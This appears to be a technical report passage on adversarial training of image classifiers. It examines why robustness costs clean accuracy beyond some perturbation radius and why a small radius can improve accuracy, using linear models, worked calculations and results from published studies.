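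It is less certain that the loss in clean accuracy is proportional to the radius than that there is a loss. Most of the accuracy on EuroSAT was already gone at 2/255, and without that dataset the average loss for ViT-L/14 would be about 1.7 points per grey level at 2/255 and 2.3 at 4/255. Even so, a loss of two to four points per grey level would amount to only 0.1 to 0.3 points at a radius of 0.07 grey levels. That is roughly the L∞ equivalent of the L2 radius of 0.05 at which ResNet-50 showed no detectable loss on ImageNet.

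## Why the cost begins only beyond some radius

On MNIST, adversarial training leaves clean accuracy unchanged over a range of small radii, then lowers it steeply at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, it lowers clean accuracy even at a radius of one grey level. A theoretical model simple enough to solve by hand reproduces the MNIST pattern and suggests why photographs like those in CIFAR-10 might behave differently.

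### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues proposed the model to explain why robustness and accuracy can conflict. There are two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, and each input has d + 1 features. The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.04 and p = 0.95, the strong feature alone gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.6% of the time, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 400y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is wrong about once in 30,000 inputs. A standard classifier can therefore be almost perfect by relying on the weak features.

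An L∞ attack of radius ε can shift every weak feature by ε away from the correct label, which reduces each feature's mean in the direction of that label from η to η − ε. The attack cannot change the sign of x₁, because that would take a change of more than 1.

The best classifier adds up the evidence from all the features, measured as log-odds. Under attack, the strong feature contributes log(p/(1−p))·x₁ and each weak feature contributes 2(η−ε)·xᵢ. Halving the total gives the rule:

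predict the sign of ½·log(p/(1−p))·x₁ + (η−ε)·Σxᵢ

While ε is below η, no rule is more accurate under attack than this one. The attacker can always shift every weak feature by ε, and this rule is the most accurate for inputs shifted that way. Since it gives the weak features positive weights, that shift is also the most damaging attack on it. Once ε reaches η, the attacker can turn the weak features into pure noise, so the best rule uses x₁ alone.

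On clean inputs the weak features keep their full mean η, and the rule's accuracy is

p·Φ(η√d + c) + (1−p)·Φ(η√d − c), with c = ½·log(p/(1−p)) / ((η−ε)√d)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The percentages in the table are a new calculation from the model, not results that Tsipras and colleagues published. The standard rule is the one for ε = 0.

| Radius ε | Clean accuracy, robust rule | Accuracy under attack, standard rule | Accuracy under attack, robust rule |
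|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.999 | 99.999 | 99.999 |
| 0.02 | 99.997 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.03 | 99.97 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 0.035 | 99.27 | 79.5 | 95.0 |
| 0.036 | 98.13 | 76.5 | 95.0 |
| 0.037 | 95.91 | 73.4 | 95.0 |
| 0.04 | 95.00 | 62.9 | 95.0 |

At a radius of 0.03, three quarters of η, the robust rule has lost only 0.03 points of clean accuracy but gained more than five points under attack. Almost all of the loss in clean accuracy occurs between radii of 0.034 and 0.038, and accuracy then stays at 95% at any larger radius.

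Clean accuracy falls only at larger radii because the robust rule still uses the weak features, though with less weight. A misleading x₁ causes an error only if it outweighs their sum. In the rule for ε = 0.03, x₁ counts for as much as a weak-feature sum of 147, well short of the typical 400. It counts for 368 at ε = 0.036 and 491 at ε = 0.037, so from 0.037 upward a misleading x₁ usually determines the answer.

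These figures assume that the classifier rounds x₁ to −1 or +1 before using it. Against a strictly linear rule, the attack can also reduce the magnitude of x₁ by up to ε, so the most robust linear rule stops using the weak features at a slightly smaller ε. Its clean accuracy is still 99.97% at ε = 0.03, but falls to about 97.5% at 0.035 and 95% from 0.036 onward.

### What the published theorem covers

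Tsipras and colleagues proved their theorem for larger radii, of at least 2η, which is 0.08 in this example. At 2η, an attacker can make each weak feature look exactly as it would in the other class, rather than just erase it. By the theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1−p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

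This limit applies to every possible classifier, while the calculation above covers only the most robust one. That classifier has already lost the full five points of clean accuracy at radius η, half the radius in the theorem.

### From a threshold to a gradual cost

In this model, clean accuracy starts to fall as soon as the radius exceeds zero, but at a radius of half of η the drop is less than 0.002 points, so it might go unnoticed. The model cannot account for a gain in clean accuracy, because the standard rule is already the most accurate one possible on clean inputs.

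In the model, the drop in clean accuracy grows roughly with the square of the radius when the radius is near zero, because the standard rule sits at the peak of clean accuracy, where small changes in the weights barely affect it. The same should be true of any model for which standard training reaches a smooth peak. In real networks on CIFAR-10, however, the drop grew only slightly faster than the radius between 2/255 and 8/255.

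One likely reason is that real images have features of many strengths, while the model has only two kinds. As the radius grows, it would exceed the strength of the weakest features first and then of stronger ones, so the cost would build gradually. Salman and colleagues' idea about fineness of detail involves a similar threshold, which depends on how the radius compares with the size of the difference between classes.

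Tsipras and colleagues looked for such a threshold in linear classifiers they trained to distinguish 5s from 7s. They measured how strongly each pixel correlates with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, and expected a pixel to be useful under attack only if its correlation was at least about ε. The adversarially trained classifier did ignore pixels below a certain correlation, while the standard one gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels.

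They then used standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels. As they added weaker ones, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is consistent with a gradual loss of clean accuracy, but individual pixels are the natural features only for a linear classifier. A deep network builds its own features, and nobody can measure their strengths as directly.

### Classes that are far apart

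In the model, the two classes overlap, so no classifier can be both fully accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that real image classes do not overlap in this way. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust at radius ε.

The proof builds a classifier that measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and predicts the class with the smallest distance. An unaltered image is at distance zero from its own class and more than 2ε from every other. An attack of size ε can raise the distance to its own class to at most ε and leaves the other distances above ε, so the prediction stays correct.

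Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distances in four datasets. The table gives the smallest distances in grey levels. For the last column, they assigned the labels at random.

| Dataset | Usual radius | Two training images with different labels | A test image and a training image with different labels | Two training images, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 | 32 |
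| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 | 0 |

With the real labels, every distance between examples from different classes is more than twice the usual perturbation radius. Yang and colleagues left out a few bad examples, such as three Restricted ImageNet pictures that appear twice in the training set, labeled once as a cat and once as a dog.

Kireev and colleagues measured a loss of 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1/255, although by this argument a perfect robust classifier should exist at any radius below 27/255. Training may therefore not find a good classifier even when one exists.

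The measured distances are also weaker evidence than they seem. When labels are assigned at random, the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are still 32 grey levels apart, twice the separation the argument requires at 8/255. A robust classifier for those labels would therefore also exist, but it would be useless on new images.

The same holds in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In 50,000 inputs drawn from the worked example, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature. That is fifty times the separation of 0.08 needed at ε = 0.04, yet robustness in this model provably lowers accuracy by five points. A finite set of points in thousands of dimensions is nearly always well separated, even when the distributions it was drawn from overlap.

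Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples rather than whole distributions. They argue that if close pairs are too rare to appear in the test sets, high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible. They also trained networks on the test images and reached at least 99.9% clean and robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. This shows that networks can represent a classifier that is accurate and robust on those images, but not that they could learn one from the training images.

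### Robust on the training images only

Yang and colleagues suspect that the networks lose accuracy because they generalise poorly, doing well on training images but not on new ones. Their clean accuracies support this for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and L∞ radius | Standard, training images | Standard, test images | Adversarial, training images | Adversarial, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 100.00 | 99.51 | 99.98 | 99.48 |
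| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 100.00 | 93.81 | 99.84 | 83.51 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 97.72 | 93.47 | 96.22 | 90.33 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10.30 points on the test images but by only 0.16 points on the training images. Under attack, the same network scored about 44% on test images and 93% on training images, so it was close to a perfect robust classifier on the training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise well.

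Poor generalisation explains less of the loss on Restricted ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 3.14 points on the test images and by 1.50 points on the training images, so the adversarially trained network also fit its training data less well than a standard one.

If poor generalisation causes the loss of clean accuracy, a remedy for overfitting should reduce it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step. On SVHN at a radius of 0.031, the gap in clean accuracy between standard and mixed training shrank from 3.46 points to 1.47. On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training fell only from 10.30 points to 8.67.

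These comparisons each use a single radius per dataset. They help explain why clean accuracy falls at 8/255, but not how the size of that fall changes as the radius shrinks. Training the same network at 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, and recording accuracy on both training and test images, would show whether the generalisation gap closes smoothly or disappears below some radius.

### Images that tolerate different radii

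A single radius may be too large for some images and too small for others. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) suggest in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* that this mismatch causes much of the lost accuracy. An ambiguous picture of a bird might become a plausible deer after a change of 8/255, and a network trained to label everything within that distance as a bird will misclassify some real deer. A clear picture of a deer could change much more and still look like a deer.

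Their method gives each training image its own radius:

1. Train for a few epochs with the same radius for every image.
2. In each later epoch, attack the image at its current radius, at a slightly larger one and at a slightly smaller one.
3. Move towards the larger radius if the network still classifies that altered image correctly. Otherwise keep the current radius if the network resists the attack there, and move towards the smaller one if it does not.
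4. Train on the image altered within its new radius, or on the unaltered image if the network gets even that wrong.

The table compares this with adversarial training at a single radius of 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 16/255 on ImageNet. It gives clean accuracy as a percentage.

| Dataset and network | Standard | One radius | Radius for each image | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
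| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.21 | 83.20 | 87.26 | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.50 | 86.85 | 91.34 | 52% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.88 | 55.11 | 63.90 | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 79.91 | 59.58 | 68.80 | 45% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 50.99 | 62.71 | 47% |

The method recovered between a third and a half of the lost accuracy. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.2 points. The ImageNet network's accuracy under attack at 16/255 fell by 13.1 points, so part of its gain came from being less robust at the largest radius.

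A lower average radius would also raise clean accuracy. To check for this, Balaji and colleagues trained CIFAR networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. Their method gave better clean accuracy at a given level of robustness than any of these, so varying the radius between images seems to matter. Training on unaltered copies of misclassified images may also have contributed, since it is a form of mixed training.

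This is another reason the loss of accuracy might begin gradually. If every image has its own limit, a larger radius exceeds the limits of more images, and clean accuracy falls a little each time. Accuracy would be unaffected only below the smallest limit in the dataset. Handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous, so their limits might be large and close together. That would explain why accuracy on MNIST stays level and then falls steeply.

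The meaning of these limits is less clear. Balaji and colleagues say that the regions around CIFAR-10 images of different classes overlap at 8/255, but the closest such images in the dataset are 54 grey levels apart. Their argument therefore depends on images outside the training set. The algorithm has no access to those images either, and it shrinks a radius whenever an attack fools the current network. A small radius could mean that an image is close to another class, or just that it is hard for the network to classify. Balaji and colleagues report that images with small radii often look ambiguous to people, which favours the first explanation. But real ambiguity at a distance of one grey level must be very rare, so it probably does not explain the loss of clean accuracy at 1/255.

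### Later theories with several regimes

Several later analyses also find that the effect of adversarial training changes at particular radii. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, study a linear classifier for two normally distributed classes, with an L∞ attack and a loss proportional to the classifier's output. They ask how the loss on clean test data changes with more training data. When every feature has the same mean μ and the same variance, there are three regimes:

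- Well below μ, more data always lowers the loss.
- Just below μ, more data lowers the loss, then raises it for a while, then lowers it again.
- At μ or above, more data eventually only raises the loss.

The trained classifier uses a feature only if its average in the training data exceeds ε. When the feature's true mean μ is below ε, this happens only by chance, and it becomes less likely as the training set grows. The critical radius is therefore μ, as in the worked example. But Min and colleagues analyse the effect of more data, not the gap between standard and adversarial training. The regime where they find that more data hurts also seems far from ordinary practice, since Gowal and colleagues gained about six points of clean accuracy at a radius of 8/255 by adding images.

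Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, use an ordinary loss such as the logistic one and let the number of training examples grow in proportion to the number of features. The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy then depends on the norm and on whether a linear classifier can separate the training data with a margin large enough to withstand the attack. If it can, L∞ training lowers clean accuracy and L2 training has no effect on it. Otherwise, L2 training raises clean accuracy, while L∞ training raises it up to some radius and lowers it beyond that. This radius depends on the ratio of examples to parameters, and the rise in clean accuracy comes from limited training data.

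The contrast between norms does not carry over to deep networks. The CIFAR-10 networks above resemble the separable case because they fitted their training images almost perfectly, even under attack. Under the theory, L2 training should then not reduce clean accuracy, but Kireev and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points at an L2 radius of 0.1. In the linear model, standard training already finds the separator with the largest L2 margin, so adding L2 attacks changes nothing. Deep networks are still far from robust after standard training, so adversarial training can change them substantially.

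Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse a small convolutional network whose inputs consist of many patches. In each input, a few patches contain a strong, robust feature of the class, and most contain a weak one that resembles noise. Li and Li prove that standard training mainly learns the weak features, because they are in so many patches. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the robust ones. The radius in the proof is about the size of a weak feature and far smaller than the distance between classes.

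This helps explain how clean accuracy could fall at small radii despite the measured distances between classes. Even when the classes are far apart and a robust classifier exists, training at a small radius can change which features a network learns. In this model, however, the robust features are enough to classify clean images accurately, so the change does not reduce clean accuracy. Clean accuracy would fall if the robust features were harder to learn from limited data or missing from some images.

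*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) relates the drop in clean accuracy to the direction of the perturbation as well as its size. Real images occupy only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values. The paper argues that training on perturbations that point far out of this region can lower clean accuracy, because the training images stop resembling the test images. This mismatch can grow steadily from zero, so the explanation doesn't require a threshold. But the argument gives only an upper limit on the clean error, so it allows for a drop in accuracy at small radii but doesn't prove that one must occur.

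## Why a small radius can raise accuracy

In the weak-feature model, the standard classifier is based on how informative each feature actually is. A real classifier has to estimate this from limited training examples, so some useless features will look informative by chance. Adversarial training penalises a classifier for relying on any feature. At a suitable radius, this penalty can remove the useless features and keep the useful ones.

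### A penalty on sensitivity

In linear regression, the penalty has an exact formula. The model predicts a number y as w·x, and a change δ to the input shifts the prediction by w·δ. The largest shift that a change of size 1 can cause is called the dual norm of w:

‖w‖* = max over ‖v‖ ≤ 1 of w·v

For an L2 attack, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. For an L∞ attack, it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, because the attack can move every input value by the full radius in the most harmful direction.

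A change of size ε can therefore shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖* either way, and the worst change pushes it further from y. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, use this to write the worst-case squared error without any search for an altered input:

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε|y − w·x|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The first term on the right is the ordinary squared error. The other two penalise large weights.

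A network has no exact formula, but at a small radius the worst-case loss is approximately

L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖*

Adversarial training is then roughly standard training with a penalty on how steeply the loss rises as the input changes.

The approximation fails when the gradient changes a lot within the radius, which is more likely at large radii and after catastrophic overfitting. It can also fail for a linear classifier, because the loss is curved. For example, if an attack reduces an example's margin from 5 to 1, the logistic loss rises from 0.007 to 0.313, but the approximation gives only 0.033. The gradient gives the right direction for the attack, but the approximation underestimates the increase because the loss is almost flat at a margin of 5 and much steeper at 1.

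When a regression model fits an example exactly, the gradient of the squared error is zero, so the approximation gives no penalty. The exact formula, however, contains the penalty ε²‖w‖*².

### Useless features that look useful

A small worked example shows how the penalty can raise accuracy. It uses a classifier that Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analysed for a different purpose. The labels are −1 and +1, the loss is −y(w·x), each weight must lie between −1 and 1, and the attack has L∞ radius ε. Let uⱼ be the average of y·xⱼ over the training examples, which estimates how strongly feature j points to the correct label. The average worst-case loss is

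−Σⱼ (uⱼwⱼ − ε|wⱼ|)

Training can choose each weight separately. If uⱼ is larger than ε in size, the best weight is 1 or −1, whichever matches the sign of uⱼ. If uⱼ is smaller than ε in size, the best weight is 0, because any non-zero weight would lose more to the perturbation than it gains from the feature. The classifier therefore keeps a feature only if its estimated mean exceeds the radius in size.

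Suppose 10 features are useful, with a mean of 1 in the direction of the label, and 990 are useless, with a mean of 0. Each feature has a variance of 1. With 25 training examples, the estimate of each mean has a standard error of 0.2. The table is a calculation from these assumptions, not a published result.

| Radius ε | Useful features kept, 25 examples | Useless features kept, 25 examples | Clean accuracy (%), 25 examples | Clean accuracy (%), 2,500 examples |
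|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 990 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 314 | 71.1 | 99.9 |
| 0.4 | 10.0 | 45 | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 82.8 | 50.0 |

At a radius of 0, the useful features add 10 to the score of the correct class on average, but the noise from all 1,000 features has a standard deviation of about 32. At a radius of 0.6, the useful features still add 9.8, while the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 3.5. Beyond 0.8, the classifier starts to lose too many useful features.

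The radius needed depends on the amount of data, and a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. With 25 examples, a radius of 0.6 gives 99.7%, but a radius of 0.06 would give only 64%. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is 0.02, and a radius of 0.06 is enough to give 99.7%.

The gain does not appear in the linear loss. Chen and colleagues prove that adversarial training never improves the expected clean loss in this setting, and here the loss gets worse because the average score falls from 10 to 9.8. Accuracy still improves because it depends on the noise as well as the average score.

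The example exaggerates the benefit, because at radius 0 every useless feature gets as large a weight as a useful one. Suppose that training instead limited the Euclidean length of the whole weight vector. Standard training would then weight each feature in proportion to its estimated mean, and would reach about 92% accuracy with 25 examples and 99.9% with 2,500. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.4 would still exceed 99% with 25 examples, but could add almost nothing with 2,500. This fits an experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, who found gains only with small training sets.

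### When more data helps and when it hurts

The table shows the weak and strong regimes that Min and colleagues describe, using the same linear loss. At radii from 0.2 to 0.8, more data raises accuracy. At 1.2, more data lowers accuracy from 82.8% to 50%, no better than guessing, because useful features no longer exceed the radius by chance.

In the published version of their paper, Min and colleagues attribute the medium regime, where more data hurts for a while, to two opposing effects of extra data. It improves the estimates but also gives the attacker more examples to alter.

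However, the proof of the medium regime relies on a formula from Chen and colleagues that gives a feature the wrong weight when its average is smaller than the radius. For an average of 0.5 and a radius of 1, the formula gives a weight of −1 and a worst-case loss of 1.5, while a weight of 0 gives a loss of 0. With the correct weight, more data lowers the clean loss at every radius below the features' common mean, so only the weak and strong regimes remain in this model. The correction also halves the gap in loss that Chen and colleagues calculate between adversarial and standard training, but does not change how the gap varies with the amount of data.

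A medium regime may still exist for other losses. Min and colleagues simulated a classifier that minimises the number of errors, using a single feature with a mean of 1. At radii between 0.7 and 1.0, the classifier's test error rose for a while as the training set grew, and then fell. In another simulation, they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes. More data raised its test loss at a radius of 0.7, well below the feature's mean. The radius at which more data becomes harmful therefore depends on the loss as well as on the strength of the features.

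Min and colleagues include the strong regime mainly for completeness, because perturbations used in practice are usually no larger than the signal.

### Models that fit the training data exactly

Chen and colleagues also give a simple case in which every positive radius helps. A regression model has one feature, drawn from a normal distribution, and one training example. The standard fit, w = y/x, can be very large when x is close to zero, and its expected squared error on new data is infinite. Adversarial training with radius ε > 0 gives the same fit when |x| is at least ε and w = 0 otherwise, which makes the expected error finite.

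The gain in accuracy at very small radii depends on x sometimes being close to zero. If x is always a whole number of at least 1, standard and adversarial training produce the same fit up to a radius of 1. Chen and colleagues prove that if the true slope has an absolute value of at least 1, adversarial training can only do worse than standard training beyond that radius.

With more features than training examples, many choices of w usually fit the data exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training returns the same exact fit at every radius below a threshold, the one with the smallest dual norm. The earlier *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) observed this threshold in experiments but gave only a loose bound on it.

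A single training example shows why there is a threshold. Let y = 1, let x have length 1, and use an L2 attack. The best w is some multiple a of x, so training minimises

|1 − a| + ε|a|

Each unit of reduction in a from 1 reduces the effect of the perturbation by ε but adds 1 to the error. The exact fit a = 1 is therefore best when the radius is below 1, and the best choice jumps to a = 0 when the radius is above 1. With more examples, there is usually an intermediate range in which the weights shrink as the radius grows. Above a second, larger threshold, all the weights are zero.

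Ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared length of w to the squared error, has no such threshold. A small departure from an exact fit adds only a tiny squared error, so even a very weak penalty shrinks the weights slightly.

Below the threshold, L2 adversarial training changes nothing, because gradient descent from zero weights already finds the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm. Clean accuracy would therefore neither fall nor rise over this range of radii. L∞ adversarial training, even at the smallest positive radius, instead selects the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which usually relies on fewer features. If only a few features matter, the error could fall abruptly at a tiny radius and then stay the same up to the threshold.

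The linear theory does not explain the transfer results of WRN-50-4, the widest network in the ImageNet sweep. Those results resemble an abrupt improvement followed by little change, but Salman and colleagues obtained them with L2 attacks, for which the theory predicts no change.

A radius below the threshold also may not be the best one, because an exact fit reproduces the noise in the training data and a larger radius can reduce this. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the idea by predicting a trait of wheat plants from their genes. With 1,000 genetic features, L∞ adversarial training at the best radius clearly beat the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The advantage faded as they added more features.

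They also derive a radius large enough to guarantee a limit on the prediction error. With p features and n examples, it grows in proportion to

√(log p / n)

This radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as in the worked example. The log p appears because, when there are more useless features, the best of them looks slightly more useful by chance. With enough data, this radius is above the threshold for an exact fit.

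If networks followed the same rule, a radius that helps on a small dataset would often be too large for a big one. The best radius on full ImageNet would be about a third of the best one on ImageNet-100, which has roughly a tenth as many images. Results for ResNet-50 are compatible with this. At an L2 radius of 0.25, it lost clean accuracy on full ImageNet but showed no detectable loss on ImageNet-100.

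### Cheaper ways to get the same gain

If adversarial training raises accuracy by keeping weights small, a simpler penalty might do the same. In linear regression, one such penalty is the Lasso, which adds a multiple of the sum of absolute weights to the squared error. Ribeiro and colleagues compared it with L∞ adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients. As they varied the strength of each method, the two gave almost indistinguishable weights. On the wheat data with 1,000 features, the tuned Lasso also clearly beat the exact fit. In the worked example, dropping every feature whose average is below 0.6 gives the same classifier as adversarial training, without any attack.

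The radius in adversarial training is easier to choose than the strength of the Lasso penalty. The right Lasso strength depends on how noisy the data are, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, the worst-case formula multiplies the penalty by the size of the error, so the penalty grows with the noise and the radius doesn't have to be adjusted for it. Ribeiro and colleagues set a radius for the wheat data by a simple rule, and it performed about as well as a Lasso tuned by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests settings on held-out parts of the training data.

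This advantage matters less for networks, where even a one-step attack roughly doubles the computation. The evidence on alternatives that need less computation is mixed. Ordinary weight decay did not reproduce the MNIST gain that Goodfellow and colleagues found, which suggests that adversarial training can do something a simple penalty on the weights cannot. But newer training methods without adversarial images improved a ResNet-50 by far more than adversarial training at any small radius has.

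Penalizing the input gradient is a closer substitute for adversarial training, but in an experiment by Kireev and colleagues it gave less than half as much benefit on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

The logistic-loss example supports the suggestion that their L2 radius of 0.1 was too large for the gradient to predict how far the loss would rise. Attacks at a slightly smaller radius halved the accuracy of Tsipras and colleagues' standard network, so these attacks must change many margins by about as much as the margins themselves. If the radius was too large, the penalty's weaker result is evidence against the approximation at that radius, not against the idea that adversarial training reduces sensitivity.

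However, both methods lowered clean accuracy in that experiment, so it does not support a link between reduced sensitivity and higher clean accuracy. Better evidence for such a link comes from linear models and small training sets.

### Attacks that remove the useful signal

A small training set can also make adversarial training harmful. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) studies a linear classifier with one useful feature and many useless ones. The useful feature equals r/2 in one class and −r/2 in the other, so it always identifies the class. The paper's attack changes only this feature, whereas the L∞ attack in the worked example weakens every feature equally.

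A classifier can fit the training labels using noise alone when there are fewer training examples than useless features. Standard training maximizes the margin between the two classes, and the useful feature contributes much of that margin. The attack moves the training examples of the two classes closer together along this feature, so the trained classifier relies on it less and on noise more. Clarysse and colleagues prove that the error then rises steadily with the training radius, both under attack and on clean inputs.

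The effect can be large. Their formula can be applied to a case with r = 12, 50 training examples and 10,000 features, all but one of which are noise with variance 1. The clean error is then about 0.5% after standard training, but about 10% after adversarial training at a radius of 3 and 26% at a radius of 4.5. These figures were calculated for this report and are approximate, because the exact error depends on the training examples drawn. With 1,000 examples, the error at a radius of 4.5 would be well under 1%, because it is much harder to separate that many examples using noise.

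Clarysse and colleagues found similar behaviour in networks. They pasted pictures of water birds and land birds onto random backgrounds and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 to tell the two types apart. The attack brightened or darkened only the bird. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the network slightly less likely to change its prediction under attack but raised its clean error by more, so accuracy under attack also fell. Adversarial training was harmful with fewer than about 200 images and helpful with more.

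In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the attack covered a 2×2 square of pixels with black. Adversarial training again did worse than standard training on small subsets of the training data and better on large ones. When data was scarce, a more thorough search for the most damaging square made adversarial training do worse, as the theory predicts if the attack hides useful information. Stopping training early did not remove the problem in the bird experiments.

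These attacks are visible and target the object itself, whereas a small L2 or L∞ attack may barely change the features that identify it. This difference probably explains why Tsipras and colleagues found gains with few images while Clarysse and colleagues found losses. The linear result does extend to attacks limited by the sum of absolute changes (the L1 norm), because the most harmful such attack applies the entire permitted change to the useful feature. When data are scarce, adversarial training therefore helps only if the attack weakens misleading features more than useful ones.
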